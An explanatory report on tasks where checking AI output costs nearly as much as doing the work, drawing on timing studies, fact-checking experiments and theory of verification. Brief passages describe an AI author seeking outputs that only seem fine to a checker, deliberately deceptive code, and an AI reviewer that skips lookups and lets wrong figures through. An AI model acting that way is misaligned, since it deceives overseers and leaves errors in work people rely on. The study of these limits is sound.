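# Tasks where checking AI output costs as much as doing the work

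## What it means for checking to cost as much as the work

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft reports, legal memos, software and business plans in minutes. Somebody still has to decide whether each draft is good enough to use, and the effort this takes varies widely. For some work, including much research synthesis, long analysis, strategy and advice, a person can trust the draft only after redoing most of it. Other drafts seem fine after a quick look, but their mistakes show up months later as software bugs, security flaws or bad decisions.

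An analyst might receive an AI-written market brief and have to decide whether to sign it. The brief gives revenue and profit for three companies, followed by a paragraph on where their market is heading. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, includes a hypothetical example of two people handling a simpler version that contains only the figures and would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes.

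Neither routine would cover the paragraph on the market. The analyst can check a figure against a line in a filing, but if the paragraph leaves out a fourth competitor, nothing on the page shows the gap, and the analyst can find it only by surveying the market again. Re-derivation means checking an answer by repeating the reasoning, search or analysis that produced it.

### The check-to-work ratio

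The check-to-work ratio is the time a competent person needs to check an output to a stated standard, divided by the time the same person needs to do the task unaided. For the careful reader in Lijo's story, it is at most 34/90, or about 0.38, because the 34 minutes include repairs. The six-minute reader's ratio is 0.07, but that reader checks to a far lower standard, roughly whether the brief reads well.

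The definition has to include the standard because checking has no natural end. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who observes that people can usually tell when something they are making is finished. Feigh says a checker can't tell, because there may be no error, or there may be one of an unknown kind in a place nobody has looked.

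A task is hard to check if checking the output takes nearly as much effort as doing the work, or more, or if nobody can establish the output's quality when it is handed over. Checking takes more effort than the work when the checker has to redo the task, then compare the two answers and settle their differences. That person would save time by ignoring the draft, though a second opinion may still be worth having.

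This report compares the cost of checking AI output with the cost of a person doing the work unaided. Comparing it with the AI's cost of generation answers a different question and gives a much larger number. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models write misleading news-style articles and an AI agent with web search fact-check them. Overall, checking cost 12.4 times as much as generation. For articles from Grok-4.1-Fast it cost 169 times as much, with 21.6 cents for checking and 0.13 cents for generation. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it cost 3.6 times as much, with 15.5 cents for checking and 4.3 cents for generation. The cost of checking differs by about 40 percent between those two models, while the cost of generation differs by a factor of more than thirty, so the multiple mostly reflects how cheap the generator is. If generation prices halved, the multiple would rise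 even though no article had become harder to check.

Huang and colleagues did not measure the cost of human writing, so their results don't establish whether a human author would have been cheaper. Their checker was a program limited to public information, and it could not settle claims that called for an expert or private data. Twenty-two cents buys well under a minute of a professional writer's time. If the agent's check were good enough, an article could cost 169 times more to check than to generate and still cost far less to check than a person would charge to write it. The comparison with generation matters to a newsroom or platform that receives a large number of unsolicited articles, while an employer choosing between an AI draft and a human one needs the check-to-work ratio.

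### The ceiling on speed

Suppose a task takes a person W minutes unaided and a check to the required standard takes C minutes, so that the ratio r is C/W. With AI, the person spends C minutes on every output, plus whatever goes on instructions, waiting and repairs:

speedup = W / (C + instructions + waiting + repairs) ≤ W / C = 1/r

Even if an AI were instant and perfect, eliminating waiting and repairs, the person would still spend C minutes checking its output. If r is 0.1, the work can go at most ten times as fast; if r is 0.5, at most twice as fast; and if r is 1, the person saves no time. Lijo presents the same bound as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job a tool cannot speed up limits the speedup of the whole.

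The bound does not depend on the quality of the draft. A better draft is quicker to repair, but a person who must vouch for every line still has to read every line, including the correct ones. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports for 24 cases, rated them about as good as their own writing and changed an estimated 8.3 percent of the content. They reported no significant time savings, because their clinical responsibility still required them to verify everything. Three physicians' impressions of time are weak evidence about medicine in general, but they are consistent with the bound.

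The bound holds only if the person checks every output and checking stays as slow as before. A draft might come with a certificate, which is extra material, such as a formal proof, that lets a checker confirm the answer with little work. This lowers C and raises the bound.

### What GDPval's timings give

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks, provides both times needed for the ratio. It includes 1,320 tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, with speed analysed on a subset of 220. Experts estimated that they took 404 minutes on average to do a task, and other reviewers in the occupation validated the estimates. Reviewing an AI deliverable took 109 minutes, as measured by software that monitored the graders. That makes r about 0.27 and the ceiling about 3.7. Lijo gets 3.56 by adding to the reviewing time the roughly 4.5 minutes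 that OpenAI's model GPT-5 needed to produce a draft.

The speedups that Patwardhan and colleagues estimate for GPT-5 are far lower, between 1.12 and 1.39. They model an expert who requests a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft falls short. They count a draft as satisfactory if graders preferred it to a human expert's deliverable, which happened 39 percent of the time for GPT-5. In the other 61 percent of cases, the expert spends time on both the review and the full task. An expert who keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one passes saves somewhat more time.

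| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speedup before any review | One draft, then redo by hand | New drafts until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o, the fastest of the four before review, leaves the expert slower than with no AI at all.

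The low figures are based on the harsh assumption that a failed draft is thrown away and the work redone from scratch. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and few people would discard such a draft. Lijo therefore treats the time needed to fix a failed draft as unknown, anywhere from nothing to a full redo, and concludes that the one-draft speedup is between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper end of that range depends entirely on the 109 minutes.

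Those 109 minutes are grading time. Patwardhan and colleagues gave graders unlabelled deliverables from humans and models and asked them to rank how well each met the request. A grader can tell that one spreadsheet is better than another without tracing every number to its source, and loses nothing if the better one is wrong. Two human graders agreed only 71 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement was about taste, since graders also weighed style and layout, but it suggests that graders often couldn't settle even which deliverable was better after a long look.

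The figure of 109 minutes may also be too high, because graders had to compare more than one deliverable and justify their rankings in writing. Patwardhan and colleagues also expect review to get faster as a professional gets used to the task. Still, for a check that someone would rely on to make a decision, 109 minutes seems more likely to be too short than too long. If such a check took twice as long, the ceiling would fall below 2.

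The 404-minute figure is uncertain too. For the same 220 tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues also report a mean of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) and a median of 5 hours. The tasks run from half an hour to a hundred hours, so a ratio of two averages is a poor guide to the ratio for any single task. Some of the 220 may well have ratios near one that the average would not show.

Newer results mostly cover the drafts and leave out the review. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied against professionals 70.9 percent of the time (the 39 percent for GPT-5 counts only wins) and was more than 11 times as fast, but that speed is for generation alone. Updated results for *GDPval* show the top model winning or tying roughly 74 percent of comparisons, again without new review times. Better drafts need fewer repairs, which brings the expert closer to the ceiling but does not by itself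 raise it.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to timing the whole job. It uses records of experts doing the same 220 tasks with and without two Claude models, and the assisted times include prompting, waiting, review and correction. With AI, the experts took about 23 percent less time, a speedup of 1.3. But the 95 percent interval is wide, from 5.3 percent more time to 45.9 percent less, and different people worked in the two conditions. The median unaided time was 2.34 hours, less than half of GDPval's median, which is another reason not to rely on the second digit of r.

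The assisted experts' work was probably also better than the unaided experts' work. An AI judge found that GLM 5.2, an autonomous system in the same study, matched or beat the assisted work about half as often as it did the unaided work. Some of the potential time saving may therefore have gone into quality. Zeinali and colleagues do not report checking time separately for the assisted experts, so their data give no new value for r. A speedup of 1.3 is, however, within Lijo's range, near the bottom.

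### Errors that get past the check

The ceiling is based on how many minutes a check takes and on the assumption that the check works. GDPval's speedup estimates rest on the same assumption. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as wrong diagnoses and recommendations of fraud. Experts classed roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic. Nobody measured how many serious errors a reviewer would have missed.

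An escaped defect is an error still in the work when someone accepts and uses it. A latent error is an escaped defect that nobody has found yet. Detection lag is the time between accepting a piece of work and discovering an error in it. If a client accepts the analyst's brief and spots a wrong profit figure the next morning, the lag is a day. A mistaken market forecast could stay latent until the client has spent a year entering that market.

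Some checks are slow. An analyst who vouches for the whole brief may spend most of the ninety minutes again, and everyone can see that the AI saved little time. Other checks are quick but miss errors. The six-minute reader in Lijo's story appears to be the more productive of the pair until somebody finds the two wrong figures. Whether the saved minutes were worth it depends on the break-even defect cost, which is the later cost per error at which the tool stops being worth using.

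Lijo also tested what makes a checker stop early, using an AI model to review briefs much like the one in the story. Each brief had nine figures, and Lijo planted a wrong one in 30 percent of the drafts. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through in 40 reviews. When the prompt put the rate at 3 percent, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It still corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. This was one AI model working from costs for lookups and missed errors set in its prompt, so the result is not direct evidence about people. It does show that a check can become much faster purely because less checking happens.

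Checking time alone cannot show whether a task is quick to check or its checkers stopped early. Finding out takes an audit, which is a careful, independent check of a sample of outputs to estimate how often the rest are wrong. An audit needs ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome to score an output against. The filings supply it for the three companies' profits, but on the day the analyst signs, nobody has it for the paragraph on where the market is heading.

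## Why some answers are cheap to check and others are not

The effort needed to check an answer depends largely on what the checker has available besides the answer. The profit figures in the analyst's brief are easy to check because each company has already calculated and published its profit. Claims about where the market is heading are harder to check because nobody has already worked out the answer.

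### Three ways to check

A checker can inspect a certificate, compare the answer with a key or test that somebody prepared in advance, or re-derive the answer.

A page number beside each profit figure is a simple certificate, because it lets the reader check one page instead of searching a long filing. But a certificate supports one particular claim, and readers can easily assume it proves more. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) counts web search among the tasks that are easy to check, because a reader can click a link to find out whether a language model invented it. Clicking shows that the page exists, but the reader still has to read it to learn whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and may have to look elsewhere to learn whether it is accurate.

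A key shifts the effort to before the answer arrives. Somebody with the answer key to a competition maths problem can check any proposed answer at a glance, and somebody with a good set of test cases can check a program without reading it. If a key takes K minutes to prepare and k minutes to apply, and the checker uses it on n outputs, then

cost per check = k + K/n

A teacher marking a hundred exam papers can use the same answer key for all of them, so preparing it adds little work per paper. An analyst checking a single brief has to do all that preparation for one document, and it might well mean writing the brief.

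For *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction of a published AI experiment, then scored 36 attempts by 12 models against the list. Almost every attempt from before GPT-5 failed as a whole, some because of errors as small as a missing minus sign, but the list still separated better attempts from worse ones. The list would have been little use in 2023, when the attempts were so far off that there was almost nothing to grade. So a task can look uncheckable partly because the attempts are poor. This task had a big advantage over most research because a published paper already described a correct result.

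Passing a test is also a weaker standard than being right, because code can pass and still fail in cases nobody thought to test. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, lists whether code passes a specific test as easy to verify, and whether it fulfils its specification as hard to verify.

Without a certificate or a key, the checker has to re-derive the answer, which usually requires being able to do the task. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on problems about networks of electrical resistors, language models that failed to reconstruct the solution also made systematic errors in judging candidate answers, even after extended working. But on reading-frame problems, about which stretches of DNA could code for a protein, the models almost never produced a valid answer, yet several could still tell valid candidates from invalid ones.

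Quick checks can also mislead in those DNA problems. A candidate stretch can start and end with the right signals but still have a stop signal in the middle, which only a scan of the whole stretch reveals. A checker who runs only the quick checks will reject many bad candidates but accept this one.

### Problems that come with short certificates

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

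Sudoku is the standard example. The question is whether a partly filled grid has a solution, and a completed grid is the certificate. To check a nine-by-nine grid, the checker confirms that the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes each contain every digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are unchanged. This takes a few minutes, however long the solver spent on trial and error.

The definition of NP covers only "yes" answers. If a sudoku grid has no solution, there is no completed grid to show, and nobody knows a kind of certificate for "no" that is always short for grids of any size. NP also includes many problems that computers can solve quickly. Whether they can solve every problem in NP quickly is the open question called P versus NP, and most computer scientists expect that they can't.

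Office work fits this model only loosely. The question "Is this a good market brief?" lies outside NP because nobody can write down an exact test that separates good briefs from bad ones, not because of a lack of computing power.

### Wei's examples

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how hard various tasks are to check with how hard they are to solve. Sudoku puzzles are easier to check than to solve. So are the questions in BrowseComp, which can send a solver through hundreds of websites, while someone checking a proposed answer can search directly for whether it meets the conditions. The "law" in the title is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

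Wei gives adding two 900-digit numbers as an example of a task that takes about as long to check as to do. Any complete check has to read every digit, which takes about as long as doing the sum. Wei also includes some data-processing programs, where following another person's code takes as long as writing your own.

Diets are among the slowest answers to check. Proposing "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Wei also suggests that fact-checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing it.

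These last two examples compare checking with the effort of proposing something, much as the news article example compared it with AI generation costs. The check-to-work ratio compares checking with doing the whole task. If the task is to find a diet that is known to work, doing it includes running the trial, so the ratio is about one. Similarly, a careful essayist looks things up while writing, so the time it takes to write the essay properly already includes much of the fact-checking. Ratios well above one probably come mostly from work like the data-processing code, when the code is badly written, because the checker has to know how to do the task and also untangle how somebody else did it.

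How hard an answer is to check also depends on the standard it has to meet. Wei counts a website like Instagram as easy to check, since engineers need years to write the code and any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. A layperson can see that photos load, but a working site must also never show private messages to strangers, and a few minutes of clicking won't establish that.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured such differences across 37 language models and nine sets of problems. They defined the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model gets 60 percent of problems right, and 75 percent of the answers a checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were consistently higher for mathematical and logical problems. They were smallest when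 a model checked its own answers, which suggests that re-deriving an answer helps much less if the checker reasons like the author. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the ranking of tasks is more useful than the size of any gain.

One of the nine sets that Lu and colleagues used was matrix multiplication. Checking a product by multiplying the matrices again takes as much computation as the original work, but the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster check in the 1970s. To test whether A times B equals C, his method compares A(Bx) with Cx, where x is a random column of zeros and ones. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications, against a billion for the schoolbook method. A wrong C passes at most half the time. Twenty rounds with new random columns bring the chance of missing it below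 one in a million, with about 6 percent of the schoolbook work. Someone could also find faster checks for other tasks that look hard to check today.

### Is checking easier in general?

Checking an answer can be harder than producing it. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the opposite intuition comes from problems in NP, such as sudoku, and that NP is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Anyone can write one by telling the computer to print a word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

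Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a checker doesn't have to cope with every possible program. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches. Checking its height would require very precise instruments and settling exactly what "tall" means, but the person can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts might get one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic. They can ask for a simpler program.

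Wentworth's main worry about this strategy was that an author might work against the checker by looking for outputs that only seem fine. A checker who sees no problem has no reason to send anything back. Wentworth also said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Christiano agreed that reviewers miss things but thought a meaningful chance of catching a problem was enough to make delegation useful.

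Wentworth's worry can apply even when the author has no bad intentions. A reader may feel no doubt about a fluent paragraph that contains a wrong number, and Christiano's remedy starts only once the checker has a doubt.

Even then, sending work back helps only if a checkable version exists and takes little extra work to produce. The halting program meets both conditions, since a program without loops does the job and is easier to write than the obscure one. Many other programs and calculations meet them too. The second condition is easier to meet with AI than it was with human contractors, because asking for sources, working or tests costs the customer very little. Cunningham recommends asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it. The customer still has to read whatever comes back, and that time counts as part of the check.

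The market paragraph in the analyst's brief fails the first condition. The analyst could ask for something checkable instead, and might be told that the three companies' combined revenue rose in each of the last four quarters. Anyone can confirm that from the filings, but the client wanted to know what happens next. A customer who insists on checkable work may get a sound answer to an easier question. Christiano's reply therefore seems right about halting programs and much code and mathematics, but it helps much less with forecasts and advice.

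### Showing a flaw and showing there is none

Christiano also challenged Wentworth to find flaws that remain hard to recognise after somebody has pointed them out. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for deliberately deceptive code and found the tricks fairly easy to see once explained. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice the hard cases even if they were common. Christiano's observation is still useful because it separates two kinds of checking: confirming a flaw that somebody has found, which is often quick, and confirming that there are no flaws, which is usually much slower.

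Correct work takes the longest to check because there is no error that would end the check early. For example, an analyst might look up the nine figures in a brief in random order. If exactly one is wrong, the analyst will find it after five look-ups on average and can then reject the draft. If all nine are right, confirming that takes nine look-ups.

The effort of checking also varies within a task, and two wrong answers to the same question can differ a lot in how easily a checker catches them. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of when language models give in to users who push wrong answers, measures this effort on logic puzzles. A puzzle might ask which pet the Dane owns, with "dog" as a wrong answer. The effort of rejecting "dog" is the smallest number of clues that cannot all be true if the Dane owns the dog. Sometimes one clue is enough, and sometimes the checker has to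 combine several.

A short refutation can take a long time to find, even in mathematics, where standards of proof are unusually clear. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method fails. Anyone could then confirm the flaw by following Kempe's steps on that map.

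Omissions are harder still to check. The claim that a brief leaves out an important competitor is quick to check once someone names the competitor. No similarly short piece of evidence can show that the brief leaves out nothing important, because that claim covers everything that is not on the page. A longer bibliography can't show it, and neither can the author's assurance that the search was thorough. The exception is when a complete list already exists. If every firm in the market needs a licence and the regulator publishes a complete register, the analyst can compare the brief with the register. Most markets have no such register, and nobody keeps a list of everything that bears on a decision.

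The same difficulty arises when someone repeatedly asks an AI to find problems in a draft and fixes the ones they confirm. Each fix improves the draft, but when the AI finds no more problems, the draft may be clean or may still have problems that this AI doesn't notice.

### What makes a check expensive

"Hard to check" covers several different troubles, and they respond differently when somebody puts more time into the check.

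| Cause | Example | What more checking time buys |
|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | The total of a financial model with no working shown | An answer, for about the price of the work |
| Omissions | A literature review that may have missed a key trial | Fewer gaps, but no proof that none remain |
| No agreed standard | Whether a speech is moving | A better-informed opinion |
| Truth that arrives late | A forecast of next year's sales | Little until the year is over |
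| Costly experiments | Whether a new diet improves health | An answer, if somebody pays for the trial |
| A checker less skilled than the author | A patient judging a treatment plan | Little, unless the patient learns medicine or gets help |

When checking requires re-deriving the answer or running expensive experiments, a large enough budget usually solves the problem. The other causes can leave the quality of the work unknown at handover, no matter how much the customer spends.

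*Benchmarking Real Work* makes a simpler division. It calls a task fuzzy if the goal is unclear, or if the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has achieved it. A missing standard belongs in the first group, and the other five causes in the second. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI, offers a way to tell whether a standard exists. Two experts would read the same task description and each write a procedure for accepting or rejecting solutions. If the description is good enough, anything that passes one procedure also passes the other. The market paragraph would probably fail this test, since one expert might insist on a numerical range and the other on a discussion of risks.

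Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts the same idea in mathematical terms. Let X be the prompt and Y the right output. The ceiling on reliability is the share of the uncertainty about Y that X removes:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of it the prompt removes. If four outputs are equally likely to be right and the prompt narrows them to two, the prompt has supplied one of the two bits needed, so R* is one half. If the missing bit is a fact in a database, somebody can look it up and add it to the prompt, but if it depends on the reader's taste and has no fixed value, the gap is permanent.

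Majumdar sorts tasks by whether a right answer exists and what information would determine it. The categories are fully verifiable tasks such as arithmetic, ideally verifiable tasks such as medical diagnosis, where more tests can help, and unverifiable tasks such as creative writing and open-ended advice. These categories don't indicate how much work checking takes. For example, the sum of two 900-digit numbers is fully verifiable, but checking it takes about as long as computing it.

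Some answers can be checked only after a delay. Once the forecast period ends, anyone who kept a copy of a sales forecast can easily compare it with actual sales. But even a clear outcome may not reveal who made the mistake. If a hundred people each build one part of a one-off machine and the machine fails, the person who built part 63 still doesn't know whether that part was sound. Similarly, when a strategy that depends on a market forecast, a pricing decision and a hiring plan fails, the failure may not show which of them was wrong.

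When an experiment would give the answer sooner, the usual obstacle to running it is money, but danger can be one too. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes tasks that are "unsafe to verify", such as research on how to keep a superintelligent AI under control. The direct test is to build one and see, and a failed test could be a catastrophe. For the related case of conceptual research, *can we safely automate alignment research* says the main check available is that "humans think about it". It argues that this is a much weaker check than those available in ordinary empirical science, which people have a fairly good record of judging.

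The last cause in the table depends on who does the checking, so the same output can be easy for one person to check and nearly impossible for another. Christiano and Wentworth disagreed about this too. Christiano held that in almost every area of research and development, people can recognise good work far more easily than they can produce it, citing computer science papers, physical theories and computer chips. Wentworth replied that in most fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, and that this itself takes expertise. A non-programmer can see that a program runs, but may not think to ask whether anyone will be able to modify it next year. Christiano's examples mostly involve checkers who know the field or can run decisive tests, so they are weak evidence that a customer who can do neither could recognise good work.

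Tools help people check answers up to a point. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) notes that people still have to operate a tool correctly, interpret its output and trust that it works, and argues that this burden eventually becomes too great as solutions get longer and more complex. Adding reviewers may not help much on what *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls hard-to-supervise tasks, which it defines as tasks with no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A majority vote removes many of the reviewers' mistakes if those mistakes are unrelated, but if all the reviewers prefer the more confident draft, the vote repeats that preference and makes it look like a finding.

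Work is often hard to check for several reasons at once. The market paragraph may omit a competitor, nobody can check its prediction for a year, and the client who relies on it may know less about the industry than the analyst. A complete list of competitors would solve only the first problem.

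## Research reports and long analyses

People act on a research report's conclusion, which depends on many sentences together and on whatever the author left out, so checking any single citation can't confirm it. A cited report still looks easier to check than the analyst's market brief, because the reader can open each source and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

### From the citation to the conclusion

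Suppose an AI-written report tells a clinic that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) do not raise the risk of serious heart problems in young and middle-aged adults, and cites a study. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) came across this claim while testing how well people and AI systems check research. A reader who wants to rely on the report needs to establish five things.

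| What to establish | What the reader does | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Looks up the title | Seconds |
| The source supports the sentence | Reads the relevant part of the study | Minutes, more for a technical paper |
| The sentence is true given other evidence | Searches for studies that disagree | Up to hours for one claim |
| The conclusion follows | Weighs all the relevant studies together | Much of the original analysis |
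| Nothing decisive is missing | Searches the whole question again | Much of the original search, with no clear end |

The ADHD study exists and supports the sentence. It found that people taking the drugs had 0.83 times the risk of people who weren't. A reader who checks only that study would miss newer ones with longer follow-up, which report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The newer studies count a wider range of illness than the older one did, so someone who knows the field has to decide whether they contradict the sentence or only narrow it.

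Even checking a sentence against its source takes care. SciFact, a dataset for testing fact-checking software, lists as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The source paper found no convincing link for common variants of the gene. But it also reports that one rare mutation was somewhat more frequent in patients than in other women, and the wider literature treats that mutation as a risk factor. The source is real and on topic, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in the dataset. Huang and colleagues ran their own AI checker on 188 SciFact claims and examined the 29 where it disagreed with the dataset's answer. In 12 of those, the source did not support the dataset's answer, even though the people who wrote the answers had the source in front of them.

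Suppose the clinic's report also concludes that doctors can stop monitoring these patients' blood pressure. That conclusion could be wrong even if every cited sentence is accurate, because it depends on all the evidence and the report shows only the part its author selected. The reader can catch a bad inference by reading the cited studies together, but has to learn what other evidence exists to find out whether the selection was fair. Omissions are as hard to find here as in the market brief. If the report never mentions a dangerous interaction with another common drug, the reader has to think of that possibility or survey the field again.

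Software that grades AI reports often checks only whether each cited source supports the sentence that cites it. Huang and colleagues object that this check skips sentences with no citation, which often combine several documents. It also passes sentences whose sources are outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

### Invented sources have become rare

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55 percent of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the test on newer models and found that invented citations were rare in GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, though some other models still produce them.

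This is an improvement, but it also removes a quick way to spot bad reports. When half of a report's sources might be fake, a reader could expose a bad report by looking up four or five titles. Most reports from the best models now pass that check, so a reader who finds that every source exists has learned little about whether the report's sentences are right. Queen and Zou list false statements about niche subjects among the problems that have become smaller but haven't disappeared, and research reports are full of niche subjects.

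In the reports that Huang and colleagues tested, 27 percent of the claims lacked adequate support in the literature, not counting errors they had planted. That figure overstates the rate for a whole report, because they deliberately selected more of the claims that an AI checker had marked as doubtful. The reports also came from older deep-research tools, which search the web at length and write up what they find. Two of the three ran on OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and current models would probably do better.

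### Specialists checking claims in their own fields

Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether experts could produce a reliable answer key for such reports. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with at least one first-author publication in their area. They preferred students to professors because the more senior researchers in a pilot were often less familiar with the details of recent work.

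Each specialist wrote six research questions on familiar topics. Deep-research tools answered them, and the specialist picked the three reports that seemed easiest to check with confidence. Huang and colleagues chose about 40 claims from each report for their importance and risk of being wrong, and the specialists judged those claims.

Huang and colleagues already knew the answers for a quarter of the claims in each batch. They made false claims by introducing an error into a real sentence, for example by moving a citation to the wrong statement, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. This takes much less work than checking a claim from scratch, because the person inserting an error only has to confirm that it is one. For true claims, they picked narrow ones and confirmed that the cited source supported them. The specialists knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that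 full pay depended on passing them.

Working unaided, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8 percent. Because 120 of the claims were planted errors, rejecting every claim unread would have scored 84 percent. At most 23 of the specialists' 56 mistakes can have been rejections of true claims, so they accepted at least 33 of the planted errors, more than a quarter, and possibly as many as 56. They also reported high confidence in their answers.

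When Huang and colleagues later showed the specialists how they had made the hidden claims, the specialists agreed with 99.3 percent of the official answers, so a faulty answer key doesn't explain the result. Fifteen reports at three per specialist implies only five specialists, though, which is a small sample. Errors that researchers plant may also be harder or easier to spot than the ones AI tools make.

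The pilot suggests some reasons for the low score. Annotators concentrated well on the first few claims but less well as the session went on. A small mismatch in expertise also mattered more than Huang and colleagues had expected. Someone who works on reinforcement learning for language models was slower and made more mistakes on a report about retrieval, the technique of giving a model documents to answer from, though both topics are in the same field. Adding a second annotator helped less than it should have, because people slightly outside their own topic tended to defer to the first.

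### Letting AI checkers raise disputes

Huang and colleagues then had an AI checker review the same claims. Wherever its verdict differed from the specialist's, it submitted its evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. The researchers repeated this with two stronger checkers, so three rounds of disputes followed the unaided round. The specialists did not know how good the checkers were.

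| Round | AI checker | Claims needing work | Share of specialists' time | Hidden claims right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First disputes | General search agent on GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second disputes | DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third disputes | DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The first round of disputes shows how the gain came about. The AI checker was right on 40 hidden claims that the specialists had got wrong, and the specialists changed their minds on 32 of them. On 23 other claims the specialists had been right and the AI was wrong, and they gave way on only 4. So they were judging the evidence and not just copying the AI. But both had started out wrong on another 16 claims, and none of those were corrected, because a dispute can't reveal an error that both sides share.

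No group of specialists rechecked the claims without AI, so some of the improvement may have come simply from checking twice. Still, judging a dispute is a different task from checking a claim from scratch, because the AI checker has already found the relevant papers and pointed to the passage that matters.

The whole exercise took over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims from 20 reports, or about 25 minutes a claim and 20 hours a report. Huang and colleagues' own annotators handled five of the reports, all in computer science.

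Those hours cover all the rounds. If the unaided round took the same share of time across all 20 reports as it did in the table, it took about 17 minutes per claim, and accuracy in that round was 60.8 percent. The hours also cover only a sample of the claims in each report, about 47 on average including the hidden ones, while a deep-research report can contain hundreds.

Checking 300 claims at 25 minutes each would take 125 hours, or more than three working weeks. The unsampled claims are less important and less doubtful, so they would probably take less time to check. If they took five minutes each, the whole report would take about 41 hours. Huang and colleagues did not time anyone writing a comparable report. If a specialist could write one in 80 hours, the check-to-work ratio would be between 0.5 and 1.6, depending mostly on how carefully the reader checks the minor claims.

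Even 125 hours of checking would not cover the bottom row of the first table, because Huang and colleagues checked only whether each sentence was true. A report could pass that check and still omit the most important study on its subject. The hours may fall as AI checkers improve. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports a checker that detected 99 percent of the errors in a benchmark of policy research.

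### Re-deriving the findings of an AI scientist

A report that analyses new data needs a different kind of check, because there may be no published answer to look up. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours and writes three or four scientific reports. On an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in its reports cites a paper or the code that produced the result.

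Mitchener and colleagues gave scientists 102 statements from three representative reports, without the code or the cited papers. The scientists had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. Re-deriving a statement this way takes more work than following its citation, but it is a better test, because someone who reads the original code may well accept a mistake in it.

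Of the statements that came from data analysis, 85.5 percent were accurate, compared with 82.1 percent of those from the literature and 57.9 percent of synthesis statements, which interpret the data and the literature together. There were only 19 synthesis statements, of which 11 were accurate, so the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four fifths. Overall, 21 of the 102 statements were inaccurate, an average of seven per report. A reader of one of these reports knows roughly how many statements to distrust but not which ones.

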